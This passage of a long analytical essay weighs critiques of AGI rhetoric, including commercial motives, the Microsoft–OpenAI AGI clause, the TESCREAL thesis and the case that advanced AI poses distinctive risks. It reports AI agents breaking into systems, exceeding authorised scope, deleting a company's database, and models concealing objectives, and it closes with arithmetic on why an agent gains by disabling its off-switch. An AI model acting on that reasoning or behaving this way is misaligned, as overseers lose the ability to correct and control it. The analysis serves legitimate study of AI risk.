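The theory also fits almost anything technology leaders do. Belsunces Gonçalves treats testimony to the US Senate, safety frameworks, open letters about danger and manifestos against regulation all as ways for them to shape the rules in their favour. If calling for regulation and opposing it both confirm the theory, neither is evidence for it. Belsunces Gonçalves also gets an important sequence of events wrong, placing the open letter that called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023. The letter had appeared in March.

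Critics also make the more practical complaint that talk of AGI weakens accountability by letting people put off problems that AGI is supposed to solve later. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has argued that the world should expand data centres despite their effect on the climate, because AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. The AI Now Institute objects that AGI's promoters, unlike earlier promoters of technical fixes, don't have to explain how the fix would work. It also thinks governments can use the apparent inevitability of AGI (if one company doesn't build it, another will) as an excuse to do nothing about the systems already in use.

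Hanna and Bender connect the same promises to a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They show that promoters of AGI were making arguments that served their interests at the time. It is less clear that those arguments changed many votes, since legislators may oppose regulation because they generally trust markets or fear China.

### Danger as an advertisement

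The AI Now Institute extends the commercial argument to people who warn about AGI, claiming that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. Warning that a machine could end civilisation implies that it is very powerful, which can make flawed software seem impressive. Such warnings can also encourage the idea of an arms race, in which the United States has to keep dangerous tools away from China, and so strengthen the case for supporting American companies.

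This argument is mainly about the effects of AGI talk, which a sincere speaker may not intend. The institute cites a 2023 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. He may have made the technology sound more impressive, but he no longer worked for a company selling it. The institute also quotes a sentence from OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement about both enormous benefit and enormous damage. OpenAI was then a non-profit without a product, though it did need donors and recruits.

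Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test because the company wrote it for the people whose money it wants. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company tells investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that some of its staff share the concern. Anthropic also says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

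Such passages are weak evidence of either advertising or unusual candor, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose risks and may be sued over what they leave out. Their length also proves little. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and is not accused of claiming that its machines might end the world, used 50,400 words. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

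Other parts of the prospectus fit the critics' account better. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic presents the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI. The founders write in their letter that they started the company largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. Here the danger helps sell the shares, because it gives investors a reason to prefer Anthropic to a less careful company.

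### The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

For almost seven years, OpenAI's most important commercial contract, its agreement with Microsoft, attached legal consequences to achieving AGI. Both companies therefore had a financial stake in how the term was used.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover the cost of computing. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* shows that the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* reports that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI reached AGI. The clause fitted OpenAI's mission because it prevented an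 investor from having commercial rights to AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft had opposing interests in when AGI was declared. OpenAI could decide by itself when it had reached AGI, and an early declaration would have freed it from Microsoft, its largest partner. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly feared a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025).

A 2023 agreement made it much harder to declare that AGI had been achieved. The news site The Information, whose report Willison quotes, found documents under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The AI Now Institute, like Hanna and Bender, cites this figure to argue that AGI means whatever suits the people who profit from it.

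The figure was the amount that would give the early investors their full return, not an estimate of what a machine with human abilities would earn. The test therefore protected those investors from losing their rights too soon, and had little to do with intelligence. A system that learned as flexibly as a person could have failed it if nobody had a use for the system, even though a dull product could have passed by being very profitable. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not then expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold was also remote.

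Microsoft later wanted the clause removed. In 2025 it withheld approval of OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit arm, using its veto as leverage, The Decoder reported. The companies settled in October, when Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. The new terms kept a smaller role for AGI (OpenAI, 2025). In April 2026, the partners dropped most of what remained.

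| Date | Test for AGI | What reaching AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI decides, using the definition based on economically valuable work | Microsoft loses its commercial rights to the technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft loses its rights, but only after this much higher test |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | Microsoft loses its exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods, but keeps models and products until 2032 |
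| April 2026 | None in the announced terms | Nothing in the announced terms |

Under the 2025 version of the agreement, OpenAI still had a reason to want AGI verified, because verification would have ended its revenue payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's access to research methods would have lapsed after 2030 even without AGI. The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

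Microsoft (2026) does not mention AGI in its April 2026 announcement. OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, subject to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison inferred from the wording about progress that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder reached the same conclusion. The inference is reasonable, although Microsoft does not say in the announcement what happened to its access to research methods.

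This history supports the critics on one important point. The contractual definition of AGI was first a description of a machine, then a sum of money, then a panel's verdict. It changed because of bargaining, not because anyone had learned more about intelligence.

The contract's history fits the first step of the critics' argument less well. The profit test served investors by making AGI harder to reach, so they had a commercial interest in saying that it had not arrived. OpenAI had the opposite interest but never used the clause. Its president began saying in September 2026 that AGI was here, five months after the announcement that removed the contractual consequences. A cynic could attribute the timing to that change, but GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted the claim, also did not exist earlier.

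### What a motive shows

A person can have a selfish reason to say something true. A locksmith who warns of burglars profits from the warning, but it may still be true. Whether to discount such a claim depends on how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false.

Suppose a listener gives some danger a 20% chance of being real, or odds of one to four. A company would warn of the danger with 90% probability if it were real and 60% if it were not, because warnings attract attention. Its warning multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raises the listener's estimate to 27%. An outsider who gains nothing from warning might also warn with 90% probability if the danger were real, but only 10% if it were not. Her warning multiplies the odds by nine and raises the estimate to 69%. If a company would warn whether or not the danger was real, its warning carries no information and the estimate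 stays at 20%.

A listener who discounts a claim must therefore look to other evidence, and has no reason to think the danger less likely than before. Hanna and Bender advise readers who hear about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social problems the speaker wants to paper over. This is a sensible question about the speaker, but answering it does not establish whether the threat exists.

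The third and fourth steps of the argument also serve different purposes. When outsiders can examine the evidence and find that a claim goes beyond it, they have reason to reject the claim regardless of who made it, and the commercial motive only helps explain why it was made. Motive matters more when companies hold the evidence themselves, as with internal safety tests and unreleased models, because the public then has to decide how far to trust a company with a stake in the outcome.

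Concern about advanced AI predates the AGI companies. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about a machine that could design better machines, and recognized that its usefulness to people would depend on their keeping it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI's founding, and Yudkowsky had been writing about the problem for longer. The concern could still be wrong, but commercial interest in AGI cannot explain why people held it decades before anyone could raise money on it, though it may help explain why so many people hear about it now.

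### The interest in playing risks down

Companies with dangerous products have usually denied the danger. Belsunces Gonçalves mentions the tobacco industry, which used the authority of science to manufacture doubt and delay regulation. If AI companies followed the usual commercial incentives, they would probably reassure people.

Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic tells investors a serious incident involving any company's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. The damage might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover, according to the passages that Nolan quotes. Even a commitment to safety can lower a company's share price. Anthropic's legal form requires it to weigh humanity's long-term benefit against shareholders' interests, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the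 shares for that reason.

Mowshowitz thinks this incentive shaped the prospectus. On his reading, it mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, treats most problems of controlling AI as routine, and makes Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. Nolan called the same document perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company about to go public. Both descriptions can be right, because Nolan compares the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's leaders appear to believe. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and a statement that AI could pose existential risks if people misuse it is mild by comparison.

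This counts against the simplest version of the advertising theory. If warnings of catastrophe served mainly to impress investors, the most dramatic ones would naturally appear in a share prospectus. A better version would be that companies gain from vague, distant danger but lose from danger that is specific and present. Altman seems to have used both tones. He warned senators about the dangers of AGI in 2023, but has also said that AGI could be built and the world would mostly go on as before.

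Anthropic's plans give it a particular reason to sound calm about AI's dangers. Mowshowitz says the core of its business plan is to have AI models improve their successors, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it cannot. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that this process could pass flaws to later models in ways that are hard to detect. But it can hardly tell investors that the plan is both essential and too dangerous to carry out. If companies are understating the danger, someone who discounts every company warning as sales talk will underestimate it.

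### What the companies gave up in 2026

Actions that cost money are better evidence of belief than statements, because an insincere company has more reason to avoid them. OpenAI took several such actions in 2026. After its agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September it announced a broader pause, which the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

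OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks.

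These decisions cost money, because a delayed model earns nothing and customers may go to a rival. Idle chips also cost money. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is available. But a company that pauses one kind of training can use its chips for other work, so the true cost may have been much lower. A few weeks is also short compared with commitments that run for years.

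The pauses are good evidence that the companies considered particular systems hard to control, but weaker evidence that they believe their broader forecasts about AGI. The pauses followed incidents or failed tests, and a company that carried on would have risked lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. Similarly, a carmaker has good financial reasons to recall a car with faulty brakes, whether or not it cares about its customers.

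Anthropic's support for a general slowdown raises a different problem. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) reported that Altman promised to match that commitment and that Musk agreed with Amodei. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

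A company's refusal to stop unless its rivals also stop does not show whether it is sincere. A sincere company might well refuse because, if it stopped alone, the danger would remain and it would lose its influence over what happened next. An insincere company could take the same position to win trust, by supporting an agreement it expected never to happen.

A company could also use a slowdown against its competitors. It would help a leader keep its lead, or give a company that had fallen behind time to catch up. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when Amodei published his essay, so the second possibility is worth taking seriously. But Altman and Musk also endorsed the idea, and a slowdown cannot improve the position of all three relative to one another. They could still all gain if it let them spend less on computing, as members of a cartel gain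 by agreeing not to compete. Rules they helped design might also be easier for them to meet than for a new company.

Anthropic's dispute with the US government was probably harder for the company to benefit from. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, objecting in particular to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. According to Nolan, the company warns investors that the dispute could damage its reputation however it ends and cause customers to delay or abandon purchases. Although its stand may have pleased other customers and its own staff, the dispute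 is the best example from 2026 of a company accepting a commercial loss over the use of AI. But it concerns government use of current models and is not evidence that forecasts of AGI are right.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

Private records would be the best evidence of whether a company believes its own warnings. If the warnings were marketing, its staff might describe them that way in internal messages. A company that believed them would plan for the dangers even where customers couldn't see. Lawsuits sometimes produce such records, as Musk's did with the 2019 contract, but so far that contract has revealed more about how the companies bargained than about what their leaders feared.

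Researchers could also test the suggestion about funding cycles by comparing every dated forecast and warning from a company's leaders with the timing of its funding rounds, its product launches and votes on regulation. If predictions became bolder before funding rounds and more cautious afterwards, the commercial explanation would gain support. A comparison with academics' forecasts over the same period would show whether the companies were simply responding to technical progress that everyone could see.

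The details of the regulation a company supports are another test of whether commercial interest drives its talk of AGI. A company that wanted to hinder rivals would favour rules it already met, such as licences only a large firm could afford. That motive would be a much weaker explanation for supporting a limit that hurt the company more than its competitors, or for a pause that began before any public incident and continued after a rival had gone ahead.

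None of this would show whether the dangers are real, since people can sincerely believe their own warnings and be wrong. Outsiders need access to the systems to test that. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do so if they are allowed to choose their own tests and publish results the company dislikes. A company's motives for reporting a danger would matter much less if someone with no financial stake in the company could repeat the test.

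## The argument that the pursuit of AGI is ideological

In "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that a group of ideologies with roots in the eugenics movement drives the race to build AGI. They look to these ideologies to explain why some people wanted to build AGI before anyone could make money from it, since commercial interest cannot explain that. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL from the ideologies' names while Torres, a former longtermist, was editing a series of articles on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Their paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power. The issue's editors believe that the industry's wealth and ideology limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications, as Hendrix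 reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024).

| Ideology | Central belief | Leading figures |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to transform their bodies and minds | Nick Bostrom, Max More |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon surpass people and transform the world | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
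| Cosmism | Our posthuman descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | The effects of our actions on the far future matter more than almost anything else | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill |

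Reduced to its premises, the paper argues as follows:

1. The seven ideologies share people, organisations and funders, and so form one movement.
2. The movement descends from twentieth-century eugenics and keeps some of its attitudes, above all its habit of ranking people by intelligence.
3. The movement promises a utopia so valuable that almost any present cost seems worth paying.
4. AGI, the machine that is supposed to deliver the utopia, has no bounded purpose, so nobody can properly test it for safety.

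Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead of pursuing AGI. Their premises need different kinds of evidence, and one could be true even if another is false. For example, someone could accept the claim about testing without knowing anything about eugenics, or accept the descent from eugenics and still think AGI is safe.

### Shared people and money

The sociological claim is easy to check roughly, because Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a public introduction to the paper, lists the main figures in each ideology. Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, appears under four of the seven and Yudkowsky under three. Together they connect every ideology except cosmism. Goertzel links cosmism to the others, since he was also a transhumanist and took part in Extropian circles. Oliver Habryka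 of LessWrong, the Rationalists' main website, has said he has never met a cosmist.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the investor Peter Thiel both funded Rationalist organisations and invested early in DeepMind. Elon Musk called longtermism a close match for his philosophy.

These links are real, but most are between leaders. A few well-connected people can belong to several groups whose ordinary members have little in common. To show that the groups form one movement, a researcher would need to know, for example, how many effective altruists are also transhumanists, and how many people at AI companies are either. Globaia notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. The paper's claim is about what drives the race, so it could be true even though most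 AI researchers are not believers, but the paper has to show that the believers are the ones driving it.

Ideology probably did drive the pursuit of AGI at the start. In the reference entry *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the TESCREAL movement to the early 1990s and its great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. In the 1990s and 2000s, when most AI researchers avoided talk of thinking machines, it took unusual convictions to work on AGI. Ideology explains much less about the pursuit of AGI in the 2020s, when large companies could see rivals making money from language models.

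Belsunces Gonçalves offers a partly different account, in which AGI serves "cyberlibertarianism", the belief that technology and free markets bring freedom and that democratic government gets in the way. This description fits the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen well. Belsunces Gonçalves treats longtermism as a strand of cyberlibertarianism, but the description fits longtermists less well because many of them want governments to restrict AI.

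### Believers who want AGI stopped

The most obvious problem with the idea of a single bundle is that people grouped in it disagree about restricting AI. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt, while Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan accepts that the two men share assumptions an outsider would find odd. Both think that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to decide the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who fight about almost everything but take elections and free speech for granted.

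Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people in it. Many effective altruists, and many researchers outside these circles, worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. In the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, those concerned about AGI also tended to be concerned about present-day harms.

Torres sees the divisions between "doomers", who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and "accelerationists", who want faster progress, as "ultimately familial". RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reported that Torres still held this view after a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, an attack that increased tension between the camps. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* likewise traces both camps to common origins.

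This is a fair answer to the charge that the bundle makes no sense as a category, but it weakens the bundle as an explanation. If the same background produces people who would ban AGI and people who would hurry it along, the background alone cannot explain why anyone builds it. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres's work, argues that the threat of apocalypse has spurred members of the bundle to develop AGI first, rather than deterring them. This is plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders worried about AI's dangers from the beginning.

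The specific belief that motivates the pursuit of AGI is then that somebody will build it, so careful people should build it first. None of the seven ideologies implies this belief, and Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and was an active Extropian in the 1990s, rejects it. A critic could challenge it without mentioning cosmism, by asking whether the careful builders have made AGI safer or only made it come sooner.

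### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists wanted the state to decide who should have children, while in the second wave individuals would choose improvements for themselves and their families. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves, since he popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

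The paper also cites more recent evidence. In 1996, leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the press would call transhumanists racists. In 2002, Bostrom's list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children than intelligent ones. He also wrote that evolution was probably too slow for this to matter, which makes the entry less alarming, but the concern is still eugenicist.

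This is good evidence about transhumanism and the Extropians. It is weaker for effective altruism, which began with a focus on global poverty, and weaker still for AGI itself. Researchers have wanted human-level machines since at least 1955, when a group of them proposed the Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name. This was before Huxley popularised "transhumanism" and more than thirty years before More co-founded the Extropy Institute, so the goal cannot have come from eugenics. The philosopher Seth Lazar similarly objected that the TESCREAL account is highly polemical and ignores other strands in AI's history. Torres replied that whether an account is polemical depends on the reader.

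Transhumanists did not invent the goal of AGI, but they had a large part in reviving it, and this narrower version of the claim holds up better. Goertzel, who did as much as anyone to revive the goal after most of the field had dropped it, wanted to create what he called "transhuman AGI", a successor to humanity and not just a tool.

An idea's origins also do not determine whether it is true or useful. Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient, was a professor of eugenics, and social scientists now use his statistic to document racial discrimination. His eugenics is a reason to examine closely how he applied the method, but the method has to be judged on how well it works.

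Gebru and Torres argue that the movement to build AGI descends from eugenics and that the eugenicists' attitudes, including racism, classism and ableism, remain widespread in it. One example comes from Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described a measure of people's potential value that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested. The measure would have deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded them only for an IQ above 120. It gave low value to people who worked on poverty or climate change and the highest value to people who worked on AI.

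This example is damning for whoever designed the measure, but it concerns a trial by one organisation, not the staff of AI companies. The paper relies on what prominent individuals said and wrote, so it can't show whether such attitudes are widespread among people who build AGI. That would require comparing them with other engineers.

### Utopia and its price

The third premise is about moral reasoning, and some arithmetic shows why it worries critics. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 digital people. Suppose a project would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in 10^40, a number far too small to measure. The expected gain is

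10^58 × 10^(−40) = 10^18 lives

which is more than 100 million times the number of people alive today. If every possible future person counts as much as a living one, the project seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in 2019 that people evaluating their actions could often, as a first step, ignore the effects in the first hundred or even thousand years. Bostrom observed that from this perspective a giant massacre could be a small misstep for mankind.

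*Whose Safety?* adds the objection that the promise of a utopia that liberates all of humanity rests on a picture of the human that leaves out Black and other marginalised people. This would be a serious fault even if the utopia could be reached without sacrifice.

Brennan replies that philosophers treat arguments of this kind as paradoxes to solve, not as instructions. Philosophers call them "Pascal's mugging", because anyone who followed them would hand their wallet to a mugger who promised a large enough reward, even if the chance of receiving it was tiny. Large funders in effective altruism also divide their money between causes that help people now and causes that may help people later.

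People who fear AI don't usually rely on tiny probabilities either. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a few decades means 800 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. That is reason enough to worry, though longtermism strengthens the case by counting future people too. The 10% estimate might be badly wrong, but that would be a mistake about AI, not about how much future people matter.

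Gebru and Torres still have a point, because a doctrine can influence people who never follow it to its conclusion. Someone who would never endorse a massacre can decide that a data centre's emissions matter little compared with the future of civilisation. Eric Schmidt argues that AGI will solve climate change and so justifies the energy it uses. His argument does not depend on longtermism, but it also uses a large future benefit to excuse a present harm.

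### Testing a system without a bounded purpose

Gebru and Torres argue in their abstract that an undefined system such as AGI cannot be "appropriately tested for safety". They reason that a general system has no standard operating conditions in which to test it.

A bounded purpose matters because it lets testers estimate how often a system will fail. If a system passes all of n independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A device that reads medicine labels aloud and makes no mistakes in 3,000 trials therefore probably fails less than once in a thousand. But the calculation is valid only if the trials are a random sample of the labels people will bring to it. A tester can collect such a sample from pharmacies, but nobody can draw a random sample of everything people might ask a general system to do, let alone of what it might do unasked.

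This argument does not refer to any ideology, so objections to the acronym do not apply to it. It has also gained support since 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, so even the test did not stay within the conditions its designers had planned.

The claim is too strong if it means that testing a general system is useless. Testers can check for particular dangers, as OpenAI did when it found that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its threshold for cyberattacks, though a clean result is little evidence against dangers nobody thought to look for. Developers can also limit what a system may do and monitor it in use. Hospitals similarly limit and monitor new doctors, whom nobody has tested on every possible patient. But hospitals have long experience with other doctors, and developers have no such record for a new kind of machine.

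The argument also applies to the general-purpose chatbots already on sale, which makes it more useful as a criticism of current practice but less useful as an argument about AGI in particular. A vague definition is a separate problem from an unbounded purpose. Even if everyone agreed on what "AGI" meant, the tasks of a machine that could do nearly anything would be just as hard to sample.

Some people inside the supposed bundle have reached almost the same conclusion. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes not building uncontrollable AGI or superintelligence and building "Tool AI" instead, which he thinks would give people almost everything they want from the technology. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which Globaia lists among the longtermist organisations. His essay is some evidence against the theory that such organisations drive the race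 to AGI, but it also shows that people who reject the rest of Gebru and Torres's paper can accept its case for bounded systems.

### Choosing what counts as intelligence

Gebru and Torres suspect that the builders of AGI have inherited a harmful idea of intelligence. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue more generally that no idea of intelligence is free of values. Philosophers call intelligence a "thick" concept because, like "healthy", it both describes and evaluates. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means saying that it is worth having, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide what is worth having. The 2025 paper on the six traps, which Blili-Hamelin also co-wrote, lists hiding this decision as one of the traps.

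OpenAI's definition of AGI uses the standard of "economically valuable work", which involves a choice about which work counts. A woman who washes, feeds and talks to her elderly father would clearly be doing such work if an agency employed her, but the same care may not count if she is unpaid. A laboratory that measured progress by this definition would have more reason to automate the agency's invoices than to help the daughter. OpenAI could answer that unpaid care also has economic value, which economists do estimate, but someone would still have to choose what price to put on it.

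Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their levels of AGI without explaining why, so washing the father would not count under their definition either. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, instead proposed a physical test, in which a machine should have to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think people can legitimately disagree about such choices, and do not regard them as flaws. They object when researchers present the choices as technical or when large companies make them alone. They also warn that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating its supporters as more uniform than they are.

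Their discussion of human intelligence tests helps to assess the claim about eugenics. Psychologists use the letter g for a hidden factor that is supposed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Critics have objected that the statistics show only that a common cause is possible, since other causal structures would produce the same pattern. They have also called the tests racist and ableist, objecting, for example, that the tests ignore how disabled people perform with the support they ordinarily have.

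An AGI score that draws on these tests can have the same statistical problem, because a single number may suggest a single ability that does not exist. It does not automatically repeat the injustice of first-wave eugenicists, who used test scores to decide which people were unfit, because a score for GPT-5 does not rank people. The injustice would recur if employers or governments used the same scale to decide which people were worth keeping in their jobs.

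### What the critics value

The choice to put documented harms first also depends on values. *Unsocial Intelligence* states its own, which include democracy, participation and epistemic justice (the fair treatment of people as sources of knowledge).

Torres has called for people to slow or completely halt technological innovation and, in another article, for an end to economic growth. Brennan replies that growth is the only lasting cure for poverty anyone has found, and that premature babies depend on technology to survive. These are strong objections to Torres's wider politics, but they do not affect the advice to build systems for defined tasks, which is compatible with a great deal of innovation.

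Brennan is less consistent about what the two sides disagree on. She first says that the real disagreement is factual, because anyone who thought AI might kill everyone within 30 years would worry about it more than about climate change. She later says that the dispute is entirely about what utopia should look like. The first answer is closer to the truth but incomplete.

Suppose a regulator has one team to assign. The team could fix a police face-recognition system that causes 100 wrongful arrests a year, or it could work on a danger with a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Multiplying that chance by the world's population gives 800,000 expected deaths, so a regulator who ranks problems by expected harm, and thinks the team could make similar progress on either, would choose the second. A regulator who chooses the first may disagree about the evidence, doubting that anyone can know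 the chance is one in 10,000 and not one in ten million.

But the regulator might accept the figure and still put the arrests first. The police are wronging identifiable people, the state is responsible, and those people may belong to groups that have been wronged this way before. On this view, the state owes them a remedy and may not postpone it for a larger expected benefit to others. That is a respectable moral position with a long history, and many people apply it to courts and hospitals. But it is no more neutral than longtermism, and people who hold it should expect to defend it as a view about justice.

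## The case that advanced AI poses distinctive risks

A regulator who ranks dangers by expected harm needs some reason to think that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in 10,000 and not one in ten million. Researchers who fear advanced AI offer an argument for taking the higher figures seriously. It doesn't depend on the word "AGI", on longtermism or on any picture of utopia. It has four premises and a conclusion:

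1. Developers are building AI systems that can pursue long tasks on their own.
2. Developers cannot reliably specify what such a system should aim at, or check what it has learned to aim at.
3. For many different aims, keeping resources and avoiding shutdown will help a system succeed.
4. People may be unable to undo a serious error by a system more capable than they are.
5. Researchers should therefore work on the problem before anyone has proved that the danger is real.

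The premises concern autonomy and skill, not breadth. A system that excelled at breaking into computers and persuading people could satisfy all of them even if it couldn't cook or tell a joke. The system also doesn't have to be conscious or malicious. An "aim" here is only a result that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, as a thermostat tends to keep a room at 20 degrees.

### What each premise needs

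The worry is almost as old as the computer. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass people and said we should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC broadcast the same year, he considered keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He did not explain why machines would come into conflict with people, but later writers have tried to.

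Part of the case rests on autonomy. A person using a chatbot chooses each next step, whereas an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, chooses the steps itself, so one mistake can lead to several more before anyone checks. This concern depends on developers continuing to give agents longer tasks. They could decline to, but customers will probably press them for longer tasks, because an agent that asks for approval at every step saves its user little time.

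*Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, is mainly about the difficulty of specifying aims. Russell compares the builders of AI to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes more recent cases, in which AI agents completed their tasks in ways that nobody had thought to forbid. In April 2026, an agent ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and all its backups. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

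Older versions of this argument often imagined machines that took instructions too literally. Language models make this less convincing, because most of them could explain why a person shouldn't cancel strangers' gym bookings. The premise now depends more on a gap between the rules a system can state and the behaviour its training has rewarded. Developers train many agents by trial and error, strengthening whatever behaviour earns a high score. If cheating earns a high score, training strengthens it, even in a system that can accurately describe cheating and condemn it.

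Nick Bostrom set out the reasoning about resources and shutdown in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). He argued that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different goals will share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose an agent scores one point for finishing its task and nothing otherwise, and there is a probability p that its overseers will switch it off first. Disabling the switch takes effort that lowers its chance of finishing by c. Its expected score is

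1 − p if it leaves the switch alone, and 1 − c if it disables the switch.

Even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, the agent scores higher on average by disabling the switch whenever c, the score it loses through the effort, is smaller than p, the probability that the overseers intervene. If they intervene 10% of the time and the effort lowers its score by 1%, the agent averages 0.99 instead of 0.90.

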